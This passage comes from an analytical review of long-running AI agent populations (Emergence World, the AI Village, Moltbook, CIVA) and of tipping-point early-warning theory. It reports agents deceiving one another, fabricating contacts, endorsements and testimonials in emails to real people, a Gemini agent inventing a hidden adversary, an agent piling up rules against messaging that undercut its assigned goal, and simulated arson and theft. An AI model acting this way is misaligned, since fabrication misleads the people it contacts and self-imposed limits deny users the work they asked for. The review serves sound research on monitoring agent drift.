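The Claude world was the most stable on the surface, yet it contains a hint of drift that the paper does not discuss. The classifier flagged nothing on the first nine dates, then flagged 29 actions on the last eight. All 29 were the deceptions described above, and the researchers estimate that they came from about six separate episodes. If six independent episodes were equally likely to fall on any date, the chance of all six falling in the last eight of 17 would be

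(8/17)⁶ ≈ 1%

This is weak evidence, because the pattern stood out only after the results were in and one episode may have inspired the next. Circumstances could also have changed, for example if credits became scarcer. But it raises a concern about short safety tests, since a one-week test of this population would have recorded no deception.

The declared experiments show one way such a change could happen. On the first day, the Claude agents passed a rule that public research claims must be testable, and rules like this rewarded agents for running experiments. Some agents later spread false claims to measure how the others would react. Clearing one agent's memory would not have removed that incentive, because it was written into the society's laws.

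### What changed in the mixed world?

In the mixed world, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on GPT-5-mini and two on Claude. The table compares the share of actions that broke a rule in the mixed world with the share in each model's own world.

| Model | Violations in the mixed world | Rate in the mixed world | Rate in its own world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
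| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Akkil and colleagues call these differences "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. However, the table compares two populations rather than one population at two times, so it is not evidence that behaviour changed over time. If the Grok agents were already peaceful on their first day in the mixed world, they were peaceful before any norms could have influenced them.

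The tenfold difference for Grok is still striking, but roles may explain part of it. In the mixed world, Grok played the scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist, while Gemini played Anchor, whose instructions recommended physical confrontations, and Flora, whose instructions suggested destabilising rivals. In the all-Grok world, Anchor and Flora were heavily involved in the first day's violence. A fair comparison would use only the three characters that ran on Grok in both worlds. Of the ten Grok violations in the mixed world, nine came from Blackbox, whose role included the instruction to "take what you can".

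The researchers reply that the model mattered more than the role. Kade, the risk researcher, broke rules in 3.6% of actions in the all-Grok world, but in only 0.07% when running on Claude in the mixed world. This is good evidence that the model matters, but it doesn't rule out a large effect of role. Flora and Anchor both ran on Gemini in the mixed world, yet Flora broke rules in 7.8% of actions and Anchor in 0.6%.

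Kade committed all three violations among the two Claude agents' 8,168 actions. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. Kade broke no rules before or afterwards. This looks like retaliation for a serious provocation, and it isn't drift because it did not last. It also differs from what happened in Vaid's coding teams, where agents copied cheats that seemed to have approval.

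Flora is a better candidate for drift. The paper describes an arson campaign that grew from three buildings on day 4 to 12 on day 12. The obvious test would be to place a fresh copy of Flora, with an empty memory, in the same town on day 12. If the copy burned far fewer buildings, Flora's accumulated memories and relationships probably caused the escalation.

### Were there 352 crimes or 237?

The company's announcement reported 352 crimes in the mixed world, and the press repeated that figure. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

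The 115 missing crimes are most likely due to a change of definition. On the project's public page, Akkil and colleagues count intimidation as a crime, but in the paper they count only completed punches, thefts and arson. Leaving out intimidation and failed attempts could account for many of the 115.

But the paper doesn't apply its definition consistently. Kade's three violations include a threat, which should not have counted. The breakdown also lists 28 arsons for Flora, while the description of the arson campaign lists 56. The missing 28 would account for about a quarter of the gap between 352 and 237, so intimidation is unlikely to explain all of it.

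The discrepancy affects some conclusions more than others. If the extra 115 crimes were spread among the models in the same proportions as the 237, every rate in the mixed world would rise by about half. Grok's rate would go from 0.4% to roughly 0.7%, still far below the 4.6% in its own world. Gemini's would go from 4.2% to about 6.2%, above the 5.3% in its own world. The claim that other models restrained the Gemini agents therefore depends on which count is right and on whether the researchers counted crimes the same way in both worlds.

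### Did deaths stop the violence?

Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed some internal restraint. They don't mention the simpler possibility that the offenders had died, although the company wrote in its announcement, in a passage Felton quotes, that crime levelled off "when 7 of the agents died".

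The classifier's flags averaged 47 a day from 9 to 12 April and 1.5 a day on the last two dates, a fall of 97%. If all ten agents had been equally violent, losing seven would have cut the total by only 70%. But Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. If both had died, that would explain nearly the whole drop.

The paper does not list the survivors, but when three agents were left, Kade and Lovely, the two Claude agents, signed the letter welcoming Lux. Only one other agent was still alive, so at least one of the two main offenders, Flora and Mira, had died. If the other was still alive, it had nearly stopped offending.

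Deaths probably explain much of the plateau, but the agents may also have shown some restraint. The timing is also uncertain. According to the announcement, crime grew steeply until 8 April and then levelled off, but the classifier flagged another 187 actions between 9 and 12 April. Some of those may have been conversations about earlier crimes. Dates of death and each agent's daily crime rate, which should both be in the logs, would settle the matter.

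### Could anyone have predicted the outcomes after a week?

Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds diverged within the first week and that their final outcomes were "essentially fixed by then". They conclude that early warning looks feasible, which would allow an operator to stop a failing population before it did much damage.

Two of the five worlds, however, had no later outcomes to predict, because the Grok agents were dead after about four days and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. Of the remaining three, the Claude world had no flags after seven dates, the mixed world had 127 and the Gemini world had 249. Ranking these worlds by flags would have correctly predicted that the Gemini world would end up with the most crime and the Claude world with the least. But using the flags to predict survival would have been misleading, since all ten Gemini agents lived while seven agents in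 the mixed world died. The flags also didn't predict the deception that later appeared in the Claude world.

The researchers made no forecasts. They labelled the five worlds themselves after seeing how the runs ended, and each world got a different label, so there is only one example of each outcome. It is easy to find an early difference between any five worlds and connect it to whatever happened later.

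The paper also reports that repeated runs of each configuration gave the same broad result, which is a further problem for the claim. If so, an operator could have predicted the outcome from the model's name before the run began, and a week of observation would have added nothing. Early data would be useful only if they could distinguish runs that fail from runs that succeed with the same model and setup. To test this, researchers could run the mixed world 20 times, choose a warning rule using 10 of the runs, and see how well it predicts deaths in the other 10.

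### How much weight can five runs bear?

The researchers ran each configuration several times but report only one "representative" run per world, and they don't say how many runs there were or how they chose which to report. They acknowledge that the exact numbers varied and that the results don't support a ranking of models. The extreme differences, such as zero crimes versus 683, are unlikely to be luck if the repeated runs were as consistent as the researchers say, but small ones, such as Gemini's 4.2% versus 5.3%, could easily be.

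All the models were cheaper or mid-range versions, because running ten agents for 15 days takes a lot of computing. The all-Grok world used a version that doesn't reason before it answers. Stronger models might remember to recharge or see through false pleas for credits, but they might also lie more convincingly.

The choice of tools is a more serious limitation. Few workplaces would give their software agents a tool for arson, so the crime totals are weak evidence of how often deployed agents would cause harm. The researchers say they included the violent tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas", which is a reasonable aim, and it is a worthwhile finding when a population never uses them. But the prompts rewarded physical dominance and penalised passivity, so it is hard to separate a model's tendency to violence from its willingness to play its assigned role. A second set of worlds without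 the violent tools, or with the same tools and more neutral wording, would be a useful comparison.

Critics of the wider field make a similar point. Rehm cites a 2026 paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues, who argue in its title that researchers should stop drawing scientific claims from such simulations without robustness audits. Rehm accepts that results can depend on details of implementation. The GovSim experiments support this, since most of the failing models succeeded when the scenario involved rubbish instead of fish. Emergence World has had no comparable test of different wording, roles or memory designs. It also hasn't been run with agents that lack long-term memory, so it's impossible to say how much the three memory systems contributed to any of the outcomes.

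Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the results because it sells agent systems to businesses. Its website, where Akkil and colleagues announced the study, advertises "verified, governed AI agents", and the announcement ended by calling for formally verified safety guardrails, which are close to what the company offers. This interest doesn't make the findings false, and the ledger audit counts in the researchers' favour because it eliminated many of their more dramatic results. But it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, using the prompts and logs that the company is releasing, according to the paper.

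The company plans a second season with stronger models. The project page lists another mixed world as "coming soon", along with worlds for GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Running new models would show whether the extinctions and crime were limited to the cheaper ones, but testing for drift would also require fresh copies for comparison.

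## What do agent populations on the open internet show?

Emergence World ran for 15 days under rules its researchers wrote. The AI Village has run every weekday since April 2025, and its agents have their own computers and email accounts and deal with real charities, customers and websites. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, is far larger, but outsiders see only what the agents post. Neither the AI Village nor Moltbook has a control group, so they are better evidence of what can happen to long-running agents than of why it happens.

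### How the AI Village works

In the Village, a claim can survive from one day to the next in an agent's memory file or in the group chat, since every prompt includes both. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents keep their memory files when the goal changes. When an agent has to shorten its file, the project doesn't allow an extremely short version, which is a sensible precaution given the AppWorld agent that cut its notes to 122 tokens. Agents can also ask another model about a past period, and that model reads the chat transcript and answers.

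Staff post a new goal in the chat, usually every Monday. Goals have included organising a park clean-up and holding a chess tournament, and agents sometimes choose their own. Staff typically send one to four more messages during the week. Agents need staff approval before emailing strangers.

### Three false beliefs

In May 2025, the agents in the AI Village had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, every other agent came to accept the list as real, which wasted more than eight hours. This was not a collapse, because the agents still held an event with about two dozen guests. However, human viewers were helping them in the chat at the time.

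Memory consolidation may have contributed to mistakes like this. When o3 couldn't find the data it needed, it often made up a plausible placeholder. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found that o3 then tended to forget that the data were fake, probably because the shortened notes left that out.

A better-documented case began in October 2025, when the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and several Claude agents emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International replied, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet told the group that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof". Opus's memory file then held both Sonnet's claim and a record of the rejection Opus had received. Over dozens of emails, the agents' claims grew until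 they were saying that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

The false claim about the benefits tool seems to have grown as it passed through chat and memory, but the agents' next goal suggests that this is only part of the explanation. When the Claude agents then promoted a puzzle game to journalists, no teammate had supplied a false endorsement, yet most of them began to invent users or testimonials after about five to ten emails, and Sonnet 4.5 did so from its first email. The agents would probably have exaggerated about the benefits tool even without Sonnet's mistake, which mainly determined what false claim they made.

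The longest record is of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined the Village in April 2025. It often misses the button it is trying to click and blames the computer. That summer it published a plea for help from a "trapped AI", and staff repaired its computer and talked to it until its messages improved. On 9 December, the Village's director told the agents that most of the bugs they reported were their own errors. Gemini accepted this and, in its memory file, described its catalogue of bugs as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes" (quoted in Kozobarich and Horwitz, *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*). But by June 2026 it had written a manifesto about an adversary inside its system.

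On 22 June, staff asked all the other agents to help. The agents persuaded Gemini to run two simple network tests, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both tests succeeded, and Gemini withdrew its theory. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, although Gemini had gone back to blaming bugs. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a November profile also written by a model, says the retraction "didn't hold for long".

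These corrections come close to a test for an attractor, because people disrupted a pattern and it returned. But they don't show whether the model or its memory brought it back. Gemini seems to have blamed its tools from its first weeks, which suggests a fixed disposition. The idea of an adversary appeared later and is a better candidate for drift. Gemini 3 Pro, which has its own memory, also described the Village as hostile, so the tendency may belong to the model family. But Gemini 3 Pro had been reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's messages. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same pattern, but the Village has never run one.

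Kozobarich and Horwitz, outside observers of the Village, say that the Claude agents gradually accepted the Geminis' claims and stopped attempting some tasks, but they give no counts. One useful figure comes from AI Digest's timeline. During a week of debates in September 2025, the agents found that they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

Memory consolidation also changed the meaning of a note. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had listed some online threads to avoid because agents were only talking to themselves there. When it shortened its memory, it changed the reason to preventing "context collapse within the simulation".

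### Why the Village can't show a simple trend

Almost everything about the Village has changed since it began:

| Period | Agents | Hours a day | Examples of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Raise money for charity, organise an event |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Play games, debate, give each other therapy |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | Reduce poverty, make a puzzle game, write blogs |
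| Mid-June 2026 | Over 15 | 4 | Help Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 | Map the world's AI agents |

Tekofsky's review found that the agents of late 2025 fabricated less and stayed on task longer than those of early 2025. This improvement in the population came largely from newer models, so individual agents could have been getting worse the whole time. Staff also removed o3 after it had spread false information for months, so the remaining agents are partly a selected group.

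A worse result on a repeated goal doesn't necessarily mean that the agents have declined. The agents raised $1,984 for charity in 2025 and only $510 in 2026, though the later models were more capable. Tekofsky attributes the fall mainly to the human audience, which could no longer join the chat and no longer found an AI fundraiser new.

Following one agent gives better evidence. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post from the project, says that many agents have shown "goal drift over time". Its main examples are Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to win other agents over to its own schemes instead of working on the assigned goal. The post also describes GPT-5.6 Luna, though not as a case of goal drift. Luna filled its memory file with rules against messaging anyone, even though its goal was to contact other agents. If rules like these build up, behavioural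 drift could make agents too cautious as well as too reckless. The post doesn't say how often Luna failed to make contact as a result.

Newcomers offer a rough comparison with agents that have long histories. In late November 2025, the Village's new goal was to write blogs, but most agents there were still debugging software from the October poverty project. Claude Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November and concentrated on blogging, according to *The Best Lack All Conviction*. Its empty memory may have helped, but it was also a newer and more capable model.

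The closest thing to a control is a second copy of Opus 4.5, which the project ran in a different software setup. Binksmith reports no major difference in competence between the two copies over four months. This is mildly reassuring, because copies with separate memories could have become very different, but the staff judged informally and compared ability rather than beliefs or character.

### How much of Moltbook did humans write?

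Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than a million registered agents within a week, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a growing public dataset of activity on the site. Agents can post, comment and vote in topical forums called submolts. Many run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, to check the site.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses this schedule to look for human involvement. It measures how irregular the gaps between an account's posts are:

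coefficient of variation = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (average gap)

It treats a value below 0.5 as a sign that the agent is running by itself and a value above 1 as a sign that a human is prompting it. The median across 9,838 accounts was 1.08, so by this test more than half showed signs of human prompting.

That probably overstates the human role. Suppose an agent posts every four hours without prompting, but its owner once leaves the laptop off, creating a 100-hour gap. If the other nine gaps are four hours each, the coefficient is about 2.1, well above the threshold. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists several such causes of irregular posting, including usage limits and replies to other agents' mentions, and concludes that only regular timing is strong evidence. Even regular timing doesn't show that an agent chose what to post about, because an owner can tell it to post advertisements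 on schedule.

Owners also influence posts they never see. An OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md that describes its personality. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research suggesting that this file affects an agent's behaviour more than social feedback does. Some agents have permission to edit the file, and the paper cites documented cases of personality drift among them. Restarting these agents would not restore their original character, because they read the edited file when they start up.

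A few accounts can also strongly affect the statistics. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes. That pace suggests automation, but the study did not verify that all the accounts it covered were non-human.

### Did the agents become more alike?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed its agents. They turned posts into embeddings and compared the average embedding for different days to see whether the site's overall subject matter was changing. They also calculated the average similarity between individual posts to see whether posts were becoming more alike.

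The daily averages soon became almost identical, with similarities close to 1, while individual posts remained very different. Each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours rose for about three days and then levelled off. The mix of content therefore stabilised without the posts becoming uniform.

The quick settling may be partly a statistical effect. If *r* is the average similarity between two posts and *N* is the number of posts each day, two days with exactly the same mix of content have averages with a similarity of about

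*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

With *r* = 0.1, this gives 0.53 for 10 posts a day and 0.999 for 10,000. Moltbook grew to tens of thousands of daily posts, so the similarity would have risen even if the mix of content hadn't changed. The finding that individual posts stayed diverse isn't affected, because the average similarity between pairs of posts doesn't depend on how many posts there are.

Li and colleagues also split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an early and a late half. Most agents changed only modestly. They moved in different directions, and were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. The measured change was smallest for the most active agents, but this would be expected even if no agent had changed, because averaging over more posts reduces noise.

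The researchers also looked for two kinds of social influence:

- **Votes.** They took an agent's posts ten at a time and checked whether the next ten were closer to the three most popular or the three least popular. On average they were no closer to either, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.
- **Comments.** They compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. On average, the later ones were no closer to that post than the earlier ones had been. The results looked much the same when the researchers repeated the comparison with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

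Influence on the site was brief. The researchers measured influence with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score when other high-scoring agents respond to it. The top agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days, and different agents led on different days. When the researchers asked on the site who the influential users were, the agents did not agree and relied on invented references.

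### Why didn't they converge?

These results are evidence against the idea that frequent interaction alone makes agents alike. They don't contradict the naming and opinion experiments, in which agents chose between a few options and saw one another's choices directly. An agent that reads 100 posts a day on a site with 30,000 new ones sees about 0.3% of them, and rarely the same ones as its neighbours. It also isn't rewarded for matching other agents, and its prompt includes its owner's instructions every time it runs.

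Li and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared social memory. The Village fits this explanation fairly well, since its agents all read recent messages from a common chat, and a false contact list reached all of them. But a shared record isn't enough on its own, because Kozobarich describes Village agents that write guides and histories and then fail to consult them. Consensus seems to depend on whether the same text regularly enters many agents' prompts. This is a guess, because the Village is also much smaller than Moltbook and gives its agents common goals, and nobody has run Moltbook with and without a shared memory.

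The measures could also miss some kinds of convergence. Agents might adopt the same trick for deceiving one another while continuing to post about different subjects, and the embeddings would barely change. *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook, so this is a realistic concern.

A more serious limitation is the short observation period. Li and colleagues list Moltbook's duration as "months", but their paper is dated 19 February, when the site was 22 days old, so their findings describe its first three weeks at most.

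### What later studies add

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (August 2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit and found that the link between a Moltbook community's identity and what its members posted grew progressively weaker. Moltbook's communities also differed less from one another than Reddit's did, and its agents mostly broadcast comments without getting into exchanges.

This is compatible with the stable averages in the February study. For example, a site might have one forum for chess and one for cooking. If members gradually start posting about both subjects in both forums, the mix of posts across the whole site stays the same, and so does the average similarity between them. But the forums no longer sort posts by subject, and researchers who measured only the whole site would miss that loss.

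We don't know what caused the blurring. Agents may have mostly ignored where they were posting, but new owners or spam could have had the same effect. Activity is just as hard to interpret. Li and colleagues described it as high and fairly stable after the initial burst, whereas *When Agents Talk* cites a study that found explosive growth, then spam and declining engagement. A population can shrink because owners lose interest or stop paying for a model, even if its agents haven't changed.

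### What can field records establish?

Other public records of long deployments are much less detailed. In May 2026, Willison quoted an account of an agent that orders goods from real suppliers and, after making a mistake, often sends them several emails headed "EMERGENCY". These emails resemble the panicked messages in *Vending-Bench* and show that such behaviour can reach people outside an experiment. The quoted passage gives no rates over time, so we can't tell from it whether the agent was getting worse.

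Willison objects that experiments like this take up the time of people who never agreed to participate. The Village had the same problem when its Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. Staff then told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. They were right to intervene, but intervening also changes the behaviour under study. Field researchers often can't let a failure continue to see whether the population would recover on its own.

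In a controlled experiment, researchers can let a failure continue and vary one thing at a time. Vaid could plant a single cheat and measure how many agents copied it, whereas the Village's staff can only trace a false claim after it has spread. But Vaid's longest population runs lasted five rounds, too short to show a belief disappearing in December and returning in a different form by June.

Researchers could combine the two approaches using the Village's records, since the project shares its transcripts with them and displays the agents' memories online. They could give Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory from early June 2026 to several fresh copies of Gemini and several copies of another model, start further copies with no memory, and give each copy a computer that works normally. If both models reported sabotage only when they had the memory file, the file would be the likely cause. If Gemini reported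 it even with an empty memory, deleting the manifesto would not have helped for long.

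## Do agent populations have tipping points, and do these give warning?

A tipping point is a threshold past which a small change moves a system to a different lasting state. A population of agents with a tipping point may look healthy until shortly before it collapses, so its average performance would give an operator little warning. In theory, certain systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before they tip, and operators might be able to use this slowing as an earlier warning.

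### How a stable state disappears

The standard model of a tipping point is the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state and an unstable threshold meet and vanish. A ball resting in a shallow valley, with a ridge between it and a deeper valley, illustrates this. The valley floor is the stable state, and the top of the ridge is the threshold. After a small push the ball rolls back, but a push over the ridge sends it into the deeper valley for good. If the ground slowly shifts so that the valley floor and the top of the ridge move towards each other, the shallow valley disappears when they meet, and the ball rolls away without a push.

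The formula that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to their opinion experiments contains folds of this kind. With the pull of the majority again set at *β* = 2, it gives these values for a group that mostly supports B as the bias towards A grows:

| Bias towards A (*h*) | Stable share supporting B | Share below which support for B collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 90% | 79% |
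| 0.27 | No stable majority for B | – |

Between the first row and the third, support for B falls by six points, but the safety margin shrinks from 36 points to 11. A further rise of 0.02 in the bias cuts support from 90% to about 1%. Lowering the bias back to 0.25 would not restore support for B, because a majority for A is also stable at that bias. Nobody has slowly changed the bias of a real group to check these numbers. But the 50 Gemma agents kept their new position after researchers removed the 35 added agents, which is good evidence that such groups can have two stable states.

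A large shock can push a system into a different stable state even when its current one is still highly stable. Agents that always use one word are a shock of this kind, and *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the number of such agents needed to overturn a convention becomes more predictable in larger populations. A steady decline has no tipping point, because the system has only one stable state, which shifts. For example, an agent's accuracy may fall in proportion to the clutter in its context and recover when someone clears it.

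### Why recovery slows down

Close to a fold, the valley floor is nearly flat, so the ball rolls back slowly. This is critical slowing down. The simplest equation for a fold, which Boettiger and Hastings (2012) use in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, shows how it happens:

d*x*/d*t* = *r* − *x*²

Here *x* is the state of the system and *r* stands for outside conditions. While *r* is positive, there is a stable state at √*r* and a threshold at −√*r*, a gap of 2√*r*. Small disturbances of the stable state also shrink at a rate of 2√*r*. The gap and the recovery rate therefore reach zero together, and they shrink faster as *r* nears zero. When *r* has fallen from 1 to 0.25, three quarters of the way to the fold, the recovery rate has only halved.

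Researchers usually have measurements at regular intervals, so they use a version with steps:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + noise

Now *x* is the distance from the stable state, and *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. After *t* steps the remaining share is *aᵗ*, which falls to 37% (1/*e*) when

*t* = −1/ln(*a*)

The variance *V* of the fluctuations grows too. If the noise has a variance of 1, each step turns *V* into *a*²*V* + 1. It stops changing when *V* = *a*²*V* + 1, which gives

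*V* = 1/(1 − *a*²)

The correlation between one value and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation, is simply *a*. As *a* approaches 1, all three quantities rise:

| Autocorrelation (*a*) | Steps to recover | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 50.3 |

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) proposed using these changes as warnings in systems as different as lakes, the climate and the brain. Researchers can disturb the system slightly and time its recovery, or look for rising variance and autocorrelation in its natural fluctuations. In the opinion example, the recovery time rises from 1.4 rounds at a bias of 0.10 to 3.5 rounds at 0.25. A round is the time it takes for each agent to choose once on average.

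The value of *a* depends on the time between measurements. If the autocorrelation between hourly measurements is 0.9, it is only 0.08 between daily ones (0.9²⁴). *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the rate of return as more fundamental.

### A town of 25 agents

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, looked for tipping points in CIVA, a simulated town with three factories and 25 residents running on GPT-4o. Each day a resident chooses a factory, and the workers there share its output equally. With *n* workers, a factory produces

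capacity / (1 + e^(−0.3(*n* − 6)))

A resident needs about one unit a day to stay alive and starts with roughly a week's supply. The factories have a combined capacity of 25 units, but if the residents spread themselves evenly, they produce only about 17. They can produce more by merging factories. They can also exchange messages, give resources away, spend resources to create a new resident, or attack one another. A successful attack removes the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker. Residents remember only the last three days.

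The researchers set the residents' values with a few sentences in the prompt, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten values. When every resident lacked benevolence or security, the population soon collapsed. An emphasis on power or stimulation kept the population small. Removing tradition produced a short boom. Some values, such as conformity, made almost no difference.

"Removing" benevolence is a misleading description, because the prompt described residents as rejecting benevolence and instructed them to act with indifference towards others' needs. The shared instructions also included an order, in capitals, not to act out of character. The resulting betrayals look more like agents following instructions than the autonomously emerging behaviour the paper describes.

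To see how many selfish residents it takes to change a town's outcome, Zhang and colleagues ran smaller towns of 15 residents, giving a particular value prompt to an average of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. The outcome sometimes changed abruptly between two levels. They report this change at about 25% for removing benevolence in the main text, and at about 50% for benevolence in the appendix. Each level had only three runs, and because the prompt was assigned at random, a 25% town might easily have had two to five residents with it. The results are enough to show a strong effect, but not to distinguish a true threshold from a steep but continuous change.

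### The drift function and the distance to the fold

The next analysis gives better evidence of a threshold. Zhang and colleagues started towns with between 3 and 33 residents and estimated how much a town of each size grew or shrank by the next day, on average. This is the drift function, written E[Δ*N* | *N*], where *N* is the number of residents. (Here "drift" is a mathematical term for average change and has nothing to do with a departure from baseline behaviour.)

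Suppose towns of 20 residents stay level, while slightly smaller towns grow and larger ones shrink. Then 20 is a stable size. If towns of 5 also stay level, but smaller ones die out and slightly larger ones grow, then 5 is the unstable threshold. Zhang and colleagues call the gap between the two sizes, here 15 residents, the distance to the fold, because it would shrink to zero if the town reached a fold.

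They also measured the lag-one autocorrelation of the population. The last column converts it into a recovery time using −1/ln(*a*).

| Condition | Distance to the fold | Autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Without benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Without power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Without tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |

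The conditions rank in the same order on both measures, as the theory predicts. The towns without benevolence had the smallest safety margin and the highest autocorrelation.

The distances are plausible, but they assume that a town's size is enough to predict its next change. A town of 12 with full stores has better prospects than one with empty stores. Every run also began with about a week's supply, so small towns could look safer in their first days than they would later. An estimate that accounted for stored resources would be more convincing.

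### Did the towns really slow down?

The autocorrelations are much weaker evidence. Runs lasted at most 50 or 100 days and averaged 45.9 days across the project. Three of the four implied recovery times are longer than that average, so most runs ended before anyone could have seen such a recovery.

A count of residents is also autocorrelated because today's population is yesterday's plus arrivals and minus deaths. Suppose 2% of residents die each day and newcomers arrive at a fixed average rate. Then 98% of any surplus over the long-run average remains the next day, so *a* is 0.98 even though the town has no tipping point. A condition that increased turnover would lower the autocorrelation without necessarily making the town safer.

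Trends inflate the figure further. If a town gained exactly one resident a day for *n* days, the usual estimate of its autocorrelation would be 1 − 3/*n*, or 0.94 over 50 days, even though the town had no disturbance to recover from. The CIVA towns started at very different sizes, so growth or decline towards a stable size probably accounts for part of the result. Zhang and colleagues measured deviations from an average population, which does not remove such a trend.

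The size of the error depends on the length of the run. For *n* measurements, the standard error is roughly

√((1 − *a*²)/*n*)

For a 50-day run with *a* at 0.985, the standard error of the estimate of *a* is 0.024, three times the gap between the ordinary towns and those without benevolence. Zhang and colleagues reduced the error by pooling 5,320 pairs of successive days for each condition, which an operator with a single population could not do.

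Even perfect measurements of autocorrelation would not have forecast a collapse. Zhang and colleagues calculated it only from runs that remained stable, so their figures cannot show whether it rose before a town failed. They also fixed the residents' values at the start of each run, so no condition gradually pushed the town towards a fold. A town that crossed the threshold by chance would not be expected to slow down first. A proper test would start with an ordinary town, make one more resident selfish every few weeks, and track its recovery throughout.

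### Why good-looking warnings can be false

Researchers in other fields have tested these signals for much longer. One of the clearest successes is *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), an experiment on a whole lake. Over three years, the researchers gradually added top predators to one lake and monitored the lake next to it for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing, although the change had already begun by then. The result is unusually credible because the predators were added gradually and the second lake was left unaltered.

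Most evidence that tipping points give warning comes from records of systems already known to have tipped. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study in which autocorrelation rose before all eight of the abrupt climate changes examined. That result leaves out the times when autocorrelation rose and no abrupt change followed.

Studying only systems that collapsed can also mislead, as *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows with simulations. If 1,000 populations live under constant conditions and 20 die out by chance, each of those 20 must have moved unusually far from its stable state. Near the threshold, the tendency to return to that state is weak. The 20 records can therefore show rising variance and autocorrelation, even though no change in conditions was bringing a tipping point closer. Someone who studied only those records could wrongly conclude that the signals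 had warned of an approaching tipping point. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with agents, since a dramatic collapse attracts far more attention than an uneventful run.

*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show early warning signals without having a critical transition. Variance can also rise simply because outside disturbances get bigger. An agent population that receives more varied tasks each week might become more erratic without becoming less able to recover.

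Many studies summarise a warning with Kendall's *τ*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently a quantity rises. Boettiger and Hastings point out that the usual significance test assumes independent values, but researchers calculate these indicators from overlapping stretches of data. With enough data, the test will show a "significant" trend whether or not there is a warning. They recommend fitting one model that is approaching a fold and another that is not, then simulating both to see how often each produces the observed pattern. They found that the common indicators could have high error rates even under favourable assumptions.

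*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) looks for accelerating growth in variance rather than any increase. Near a fold, variance should grow in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is how far outside conditions are from the fold. The method raises an alarm only when an accelerating curve fits clearly better than a straight line at three successive settings. In one simulated system, it detected the approaching fold in all 100 runs but was less good at locating it, and the earliest alarms placed the fold much too close. The method also used 100 measurements at each of up to 50 settings, which few agent experiments could supply.

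### Honey bees and collapses without warning

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared five beehives infested with parasitic mites to five treated hives in northern Italy. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Four of the infested colonies later collapsed, and all the treated ones survived.

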